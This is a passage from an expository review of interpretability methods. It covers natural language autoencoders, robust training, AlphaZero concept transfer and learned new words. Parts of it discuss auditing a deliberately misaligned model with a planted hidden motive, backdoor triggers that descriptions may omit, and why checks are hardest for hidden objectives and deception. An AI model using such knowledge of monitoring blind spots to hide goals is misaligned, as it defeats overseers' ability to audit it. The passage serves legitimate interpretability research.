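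It is also unclear where the information in the successful descriptions came from. The NLA's training text did not include the invented documents, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about them. It might have decoded the motive from the activation, or it might have detected only something related to chocolate there and filled in the rest from its earlier training. Either would help an auditor by revealing what the model has learned, but only the first would show that the motive was active at that moment. Repeating the audit with a verbalizer copied from a clean model would help distinguish the two.

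### How often the descriptions are false

NLA descriptions often contain invented details, which researchers call confabulations. In the couplet example, descriptions quoted phrases that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Given a passage on Korean history, the NLA might name a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend looking for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims.

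*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. Some of these claims may still be correct about the activation, because the warm start taught the verbalizer to describe what might come next. If it correctly described a planned word, the text so far would not support that description.

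The descriptions were still informative. Another language model, which saw only the description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten options with 97% to 99% accuracy. A description can therefore be mostly wrong in its details and still reveal a lot about its source.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three smaller models and found that unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose. They argue that the loss rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not its claims are true.

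The loss can also fail to reward true information. Since the activation and its estimate both have length 1, the smallest average error the reconstructor can achieve for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[h \mid z]\big\|.$$

A description affects the error only through the average of the activations that fit it. In Lek and colleagues' example, an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, and so do all four directions together. The error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer does not reduce it by giving this true and useful information.

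Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now settles the matter. The table shows how often a reader model answered questions about the source correctly from the description alone, and how many claims the source did not support:

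| Target model | Method | Correct answers | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released NLA | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| | Retrained NLA | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released NLA | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| | Retrained NLA | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained NLA | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% |

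Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims still lacked support.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Dingeto replaced specific claims in a released NLA's descriptions with false alternatives and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the original claims. This figure is a lower bound, because the test often missed information that the activation did contain.

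Denamganaï used the reconstructor to choose between descriptions. It ranked the right description above those of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time across 35 cases, which is compatible with guessing given the standard error of 6.7 points. Denamganaï also had to assume that the NLA's original descriptions were true. Some of them probably contained errors, which would make the choice harder.

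### Training that starts from false descriptions

If the reconstruction loss favoured true descriptions, an NLA that started with false ones should learn to correct them. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested this in the summer of 2026. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with an ordinary warm start and one with a warm start on false statements that Claude wrote about related topics. Given an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

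After the reinforcement learning, another Claude model split the descriptions of 1,000 new passages into claims and scored them from 0 to 1. The percentages are averages that include partial credit:

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs recovered the activations almost equally well, but the ordinary one made about ten times as many plausible claims. Even its claims became less plausible during training, which agrees with the results of Lek and colleagues.

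The judge compared the claims with the passage without access to the activation, so it measured plausibility. A claim that is false about the passage could still be true of the model's internal state. If the model misreads the passage, for example, an accurate description of its activation should conflict with the text. But such misreadings are unlikely to explain a plausibility score of 0.7%.

A false description can still be useful if it is false in a consistent way. If a verbalizer always wrote "cats" for passages about dogs and "dogs" for passages about cats, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, and the false descriptions would be as informative as correct ones. The swap would survive translation into French because it depends on what the words mean, not on how they are written. The paraphrase tests described above therefore cannot rule out such a code. Replacing the reconstructor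 with an independently trained one, as Dingeto did, could reveal it.

The MATS experiments also suggest a more ordinary explanation, which is that a few true words at the end may account for most of a description's FVE, even if the rest of it is wrong. When Claude was told to write falsehoods, it still usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and so did the NLA it trained. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the final words reached an FVE of 0.67.

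Two further experiments support the method. In one, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but stopped completely within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the total. In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did.

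A sentence that appears in every description cannot help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it uses up part of the 150-token limit. Training on this loss therefore removes bias that carries no information, but it can leave false statements that vary with the input, which are harder for a reader to detect.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that these descriptions have a deeper problem than invented details. In their example, a description links a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the state, and the second is a claim about what the state does. If the reconstructor can find the activation from the words alone, deleting the second part does not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating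 the reader's social class, makes the reconstruction worse only if the new wording shifts it.

The reward depends on the text only through $R(z)$, so two descriptions with the same reconstruction get the same score, even if only one of them explains the activation correctly.

Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model give more odd numbers, so the claim about reward seems to have captured something that influenced its choice. Šekrst and Geld answer that the edited word picked out a different region of activation space, and that the model's response to this region is separate evidence. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a word that led to the same region but described it wrongly. They also note that the model may have responded to the added vector as it would to a new instruction, which would not show that the original state was a belief about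 rewards.

This answer is right about the score, but by its own account, interventions can test the claims that the score cannot. How much an intervention proves depends on its controls. The "mouse" vector, which the reconstructor created from text, might make the model write about mice even where it had never planned to write about a rabbit. Adding the same vector to a poem with no rabbit in its description would test this. If mice appeared there as often, the experiment would show what the vector does but provide little evidence about what the original activation contained.

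Šekrst and Geld propose a similar check for routine use. An inspector would edit a claim about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the inspector would steer the model with the difference and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. They also want reports to separate claims that identify a state from claims about its role. They worry most that independent checks are hardest for hidden objectives and deception, the cases where inspectors most want to use NLAs.

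A large experiment supports the distinction between identifying and explaining. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

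They then asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Agents that could consult an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a model trained to answer questions about activations did no better than agents that saw only the conversation. The tools helped in some cases but misled the agent in others. The NLA's output almost always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

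This negative result is consistent with the audit. The misaligned model had a single hidden motive, planted by its developers, and naming it was enough to succeed. In ordinary conversations, the agent could already see most of the relevant concepts and needed to know how they were connected. Three of the four researchers in this study also helped develop NLAs, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the result.

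### Whose knowledge a description conveys

A verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer the topic of a text from an activation and then write from its own knowledge of that topic, as an image generator given a curved edge may add the rest of a bird. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of an ordinary language model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a language model to answer questions about activations.

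Earlier work had tested these methods with questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a language model that saw the original text but no activations. With Llama 3.1, this text-only baseline averaged 64% accuracy across six kinds of question, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes (38%). With Ministral, it averaged 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. Accuracy on these questions therefore cannot show whether a method reveals anything about the target model beyond the text that model has read.

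A better test needs facts that the target has learned and the describing model has not. Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, trained only the target on their biographies, and confirmed that it had learned the facts. Both methods scored 0% on all six kinds of question about these people. In another version, the people had realistic names but shuffled attributes, so a name was no longer a clue to the right country. The descriptions matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than those the target had learned.

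Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training the describing model on facts about the invented people but not the target model. A faithful description should have contained none of these facts, but the two methods gave the "correct" answers 12% to 50% of the time. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the methods were still reporting facts that the target model did not have.

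The score may also have been 0% because the activations did not contain the facts in a form that any method could easily read. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on activations from a related set of invented people, and it was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The reversed experiment does not have this problem, so it is stronger evidence that a describing model can supply its own knowledge.

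These results do not carry over directly to NLAs, which have a different training objective and use a copy of the target as the verbalizer. Because the two models share most of their knowledge, the verbalizer is less likely to add facts that the target never learned. But it is also harder to tell whether a statement came from the activation or from the verbalizer's memory, which is a problem in the audit of the misaligned model.

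### What English may leave out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that an activation may contain information that a language model cannot put into words. In their example, a model with a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave may be unable to name the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They call the concern speculative, and the NLA still helped in their audit.

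*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that language models have a privileged set of representations available for report, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. A verbalizer might learn to describe some of that processing, because its training rewards it for conveying whatever helps to reconstruct the activation, but it has to use words that its warm start made likely.

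Descriptions with a high FVE could still omit something important. Suppose a trigger affects one activation in 10,000 and shifts it by a squared distance equal to the average variance of the activations. Omitting the trigger from every description would then lower FVE by only about 0.0001. The NLAs for Claude leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, so a loss that small would be impossible to notice, and training would barely reward the verbalizer for mentioning the trigger.

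If the trigger has no ordinary name, the verbalizer may leave it out or use the nearest familiar word. Readers can't detect the omission from a fluent description, even by comparing it with the source text, because every claim in the description could be true. New words for such features might help, but someone would first have to know the features exist.

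## Changing the network or the vocabulary instead of the explanation

The methods described so far leave the network unchanged and constrain the picture or text that explains it. Researchers can instead train the network to use features that people recognize, or teach people the concepts that the network already uses. If they keep a strong prior, they can run controls to measure how much of the explanation comes from that prior.

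### Training a network to ignore fragile patterns

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average error on the training images. Robust training, or adversarial training, looks for the weights that give the lowest average error after an adversary has made the most harmful small change to every image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

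Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L_\theta$ for the network's error and $\Delta$ for the set of allowed changes. Training alternates between the two problems. It keeps the weights fixed and takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to increase the error, then keeps the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on them.

This turns non-robust features into a liability. In the earlier example with two measurements, centred on $\pm 1$ and $\pm 0.1$, the best ordinary classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40 and is right 98.7% of the time. Now suppose an adversary can shift each measurement by 0.2. With weights of 1 and $w$, where $w$ is positive, a typical member of the positive class scores

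$$(1 - 0.2) + w\,(0.1 - 0.2) = 0.8 - 0.1w.$$

Any weight on the second measurement lowers this score. At $w = 40$ the score is $-3.2$, and the classifier is right only 7.6% of the time under attack. Robust training would therefore set $w$ to zero, which raises accuracy under attack to 78.8% but lowers accuracy on unaltered data to 84.1%. The classifier loses this accuracy because it no longer uses a pattern that predicts the label.

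Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained a ResNet50 this way and ran activation maximization on units in the last layer before the class outputs, with no regularizer or generator. For a given unit, the search produced the same recognizable pattern whether it started from noise or from unrelated photographs. Similar patterns appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Maximizing one unit added stripes to photographs, and maximizing another added red limbs. With an ordinary ResNet50, the result often looked like the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. Jitter and rotation improved the pictures from another ordinary network, VGG16, but those pictures were still much less clear than the ones from the first ResNet50.

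In a second test, Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph until its late-layer activations matched those of a target photograph. The altered photograph tended to keep its original appearance when they used the ordinary network, but it came to resemble the target when they used the robust one, even when the target belonged to a class that was not in the training data.

These comparisons rely on displayed examples, but they agree with experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people understood synthetic images from a robust network better than those from an ordinary one.

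Robust training also imposes a prior, because researchers choose the perturbations in $\Delta$ to be changes that people ignore. But this prior shapes the network's weights, so the picture needs no further constraint and can accurately show what activates the trained network.

### The cost in accuracy and computing

The robust ResNet50 classified 57.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard version. Newer robust networks do better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers published up to 2024 with ordinary ones of the same or similar design. The 30 ImageNet classifiers among them were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts. This may understate the loss of accuracy, because the ordinary ImageNet networks were trained with their original recipes instead of later, improved ones. The ten most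 robust ImageNet classifiers averaged 77.9%, while the best ordinary classifier reached 91.0%.

The extra computing comes from the attack. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does each update of the weights. Engstrom and colleagues used seven attack steps per update, so training takes about eight times as much computing as usual for the same number of updates. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that this extra computing has limited robust training on large datasets, and reduces the number of steps on ImageNet from ten to three. By the same count, training with three steps takes about four times as much computing as usual.

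### Robust networks and human categories

Readable features do not guarantee that a network categorizes images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used the generator BigGAN to make 1,008 images to which two robust classifiers gave different labels, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". Sixty people chose between the two labels. The four classifiers involved matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched each person's choices at least 85% of the time.

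The two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image, so whenever one agreed with a person, the other disagreed, and their average score had to be about 50%. This makes the scores less striking than they look, but they do show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the rest.

Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement among participants. The images were chosen to divide robust classifiers, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. Still, a robust network can produce a convincing picture of a lion and differ from people in which animals it labels as lions.

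### Explaining a different network

A more basic objection to robust training as a way of explaining a network is that it produces a different one. Suppose a hospital uses an ordinary classifier and an inspector wants to know what one of its units responds to. The inspector could train a robust version and get readable pictures, but they would describe the new network, whose units need not correspond to the old ones. The two networks also differ most in their use of fragile patterns, which may be what the inspector is worried about. If the original contains a planted trigger, retraining on clean photographs would produce a network without the trigger and leave the one in use unchanged.

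Using only the gradient of a robust network has a similar problem. In the counterfactual images of Augustin and colleagues, a second, robust classifier supplied most of the changes people could recognize.

The objection no longer applies if the hospital replaces its classifier with the robust one, because the pictures then describe the network that makes the decisions. But the hospital has to accept the loss of accuracy, and an outside inspector usually cannot choose to replace the classifier.

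### What a readable gradient shows

Robust networks give readable pictures because their gradients are readable, and Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose an explanation. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. For a small random change $u$ to an image $x$, the output $f$ changes by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot u$. If $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the change that leads away from the surface, and $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$ the corresponding part of the gradient, then

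$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]} \approx \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

If a network hardly reacts to changes that lead away from natural images, its gradient lies almost entirely along the surface those images form, so following the gradient adds natural-looking content.

Robust training does not explicitly favour these directions. But a network has to react to some changes along the surface to tell the classes apart, while it can stop reacting to changes away from the surface without losing accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-10, moderate robust training reduced sensitivity only to changes away from the surface. Stronger training also reduced sensitivity to changes along it, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients were most readable at intermediate levels of robustness.

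Srinivas and colleagues measured readability by comparing each gradient with one from a diffusion model trained on similar images. A high score therefore shows that the gradient resembles the structure of natural images, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. They also found some evidence that the gradients pick out the relevant content. When they added an irrelevant letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was smaller in an ordinary network.

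That test worked because the letter had nothing to do with the label. In the earlier example of cows that always stand on grass, a robust network could rely on the grass, and following its readable gradient would add more grass to the image. The gradient would be faithful, but an inspector could not tell from readability alone whether the network had learned about cows.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more fundamental doubt. A classifier usually converts its class scores $s_i$ into probabilities with the softmax formula:

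$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each score changes from $\nabla s_i$ to $\nabla s_i + \nabla g$. By choosing $g$, someone could make the gradient look like almost anything without changing any of the network's decisions. The same trick would alter pictures made by maximizing a class score. Maximizing the log probability instead avoids this problem, because $g$ cancels out.

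Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients look structured when the scores happen to model what each class looks like, which classification does not require. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, add that several popular methods produce better-looking heat maps than the plain gradient but fail basic checks that the plain gradient passes. A readable gradient is therefore a reason to test a hypothesis about the network, but the test must use other evidence.

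### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

If a network's concepts are unfamiliar but useful, people might learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried teaching AlphaZero's concepts to some of the world's best chess players. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves.

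The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it considered and rejected. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same point of a rejected one. They looked for a direction $v$ with

$$v^{\top} z_t^+ > v^{\top} z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t,$$

and favoured directions with few non-zero entries. Such a direction stands for something that increases throughout AlphaZero's plan. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

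Most directions found this way are of little use, so the researchers applied two filters:

- The concept had to be teachable to another network. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It had to learn more than it did from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Requiring a student that did not already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates.
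- The concept had to be new. They kept a direction only if activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than activations from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept.

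| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The study gives a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small. If each rise or fall was at least one puzzle, the standard error across concepts must be about 0.3 or more. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

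It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Unlike the student networks, which were compared with networks trained on random positions, the grandmasters had no comparison group. They may have learned the specific concepts, or learned to look for the kind of surprising move AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players at this level already look for such moves. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would help settle the question.

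The grandmasters' comments suggest that at least some of the ideas were unfamiliar. One concept included a plan that provokes a small weakness near the opponent's king and later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. A grandmaster called an idea from another puzzle for the same concept useful but "not natural". That grandmaster's score on the concept's puzzles rose from none of four to two of four. The researchers found the concept hard to describe and warned that their explanation might not fully capture it.

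The method therefore avoids a fluent description that could distort the concept, but it teaches through examples, which are themselves ambiguous. As with photographs of birds on branches, a learner may pick up something that merely accompanies the concept. New puzzles can expose this mistake only if one appears without the other. Chess also makes the test unusually easy, since researchers can compare each answer with AlphaZero's move.

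Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found another sign of unfamiliar concepts in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, but they may also store familiar concepts in a form that is harder to detect, or discard those concepts after using them to help choose a move.

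### Inventing words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new names for a network's concepts. A familiar name encourages people to assume a concept matches their own. Researchers who find a neuron that tracks the mood of a text may call it a "sentiment neuron" and stop looking for ways it differs from human sentiment. A new word would remind them that the concept still needs investigation.

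One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary English could replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people could describe a house every time they mentioned one, but the description would be hard to combine with other words. They accept that a name only lets people refer to a concept, and that people may still not understand it.

Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents this word, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. In one experiment, they had Google's Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. When asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma produced answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". When asked for the opposite, it refused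 to give a tiramisu recipe, which fits the low scores it often gave to refusals. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but the difference in scores is small.

In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple kinds of answer and asked the model what each word meant. To check its replies, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's own synonym or description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The table shows how much of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training examples each version reproduced:

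| Kind of answer | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

Most of the longer descriptions worked well, so the model could often put what it had learned into useful English. Because the test is an intervention, it is stronger than judging whether a description sounds right. But a description that produces short answers may work simply because it is an instruction to answer briefly, without explaining how the new word works inside the model.

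Some synonyms had effects that people would not expect. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

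Other examples may have a simpler explanation, which is that the synonyms describe where training started instead of what the model learned. Each new word started with the numbers of an existing word, and several synonyms resemble that starting word. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which had almost no effect. This explanation fits "lack" less well, because that experiment started from a word with little meaning. Odd requests don't always shorten the answer either, since asking for "a record answer" did not change the number of sentences.

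Most of these experiments give a model a new word for something people already understand, such as brevity. They show that a word can control a model and that the model can partly explain the word. Only the AlphaZero study tested whether people could learn an unfamiliar concept, and it used no words.

### Separating the unit from the prior

An inspector who cannot retrain the network or learn its concepts can still test how much a prior contributes. One way is to show the explanation at several prior strengths, together with the activation at each. The earlier example of a unit with activation $3a + b$, where $a$ is the strength of a texture and $b$ that of a shape, shows what this would reveal:

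| Penalty on texture | Texture in the picture | Shape in the picture | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 |

Unlike the last picture alone, the whole series shows that the penalty removed the texture and most of the activation with it.

Yosinski and colleagues compared four combinations of regularizers, and Zhou and colleagues compared several values of $\beta$. In both comparisons, pictures of the same unit changed noticeably with the setting.

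A second control is to run the same generator when there is nothing meaningful to explain. The researcher replaces the unit with a random direction in activation space, or the network's weights with random numbers, then shows raters the real and random sets of pictures without telling them which are which. If raters find a clear concept in 74% of the real sets and 70% of the random ones, most of the clarity comes from the generator. But a random direction in a trained network still mixes real features, and a random network may steer the generator so weakly that the comparison is too easy to pass.

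The saliency-map test with random weights is the best-known control of this kind. Väth and colleagues applied the idea to counterfactual images and traced the recognizable changes to a second, robust classifier. Zhou and colleagues ran a partial version, comparing sparse autoencoder features with single neurons using the same generator but no random units. For text, the closest equivalent is the experiment in which Li and colleagues taught facts only to the describing model.

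The third control changes the supposed cause and checks the effect. For example, Casper and colleagues used a photograph of a traffic light to test a hypothesis about bees and flies that a synthesized patch had suggested. The photograph came from outside the generator, so the result could not be an artifact of the generator. The test of DEXTER's cues was weaker because Stable Diffusion also produced the test images. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, reports that strengthening concept directions inside the network changed its choice of moves.

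Interventions also need a comparison, because adding any large vector to a network's activations may change its behaviour. Adding a concept's vector should have a larger effect than adding a random vector of the same size. The "reward" and "penalty" experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues passed this check.

These controls can show that a prior added something, but they may not reveal a pattern that the prior excludes at every strength. Comparing the activation with that from a less constrained search gives some warning of such a pattern. On the vision transformer FlexiViT, for example, dropping some of MACO's constraints more than doubled the class output. The difference shows that the unit responds much more strongly to something the readable picture leaves out, but it doesn't identify what that is.
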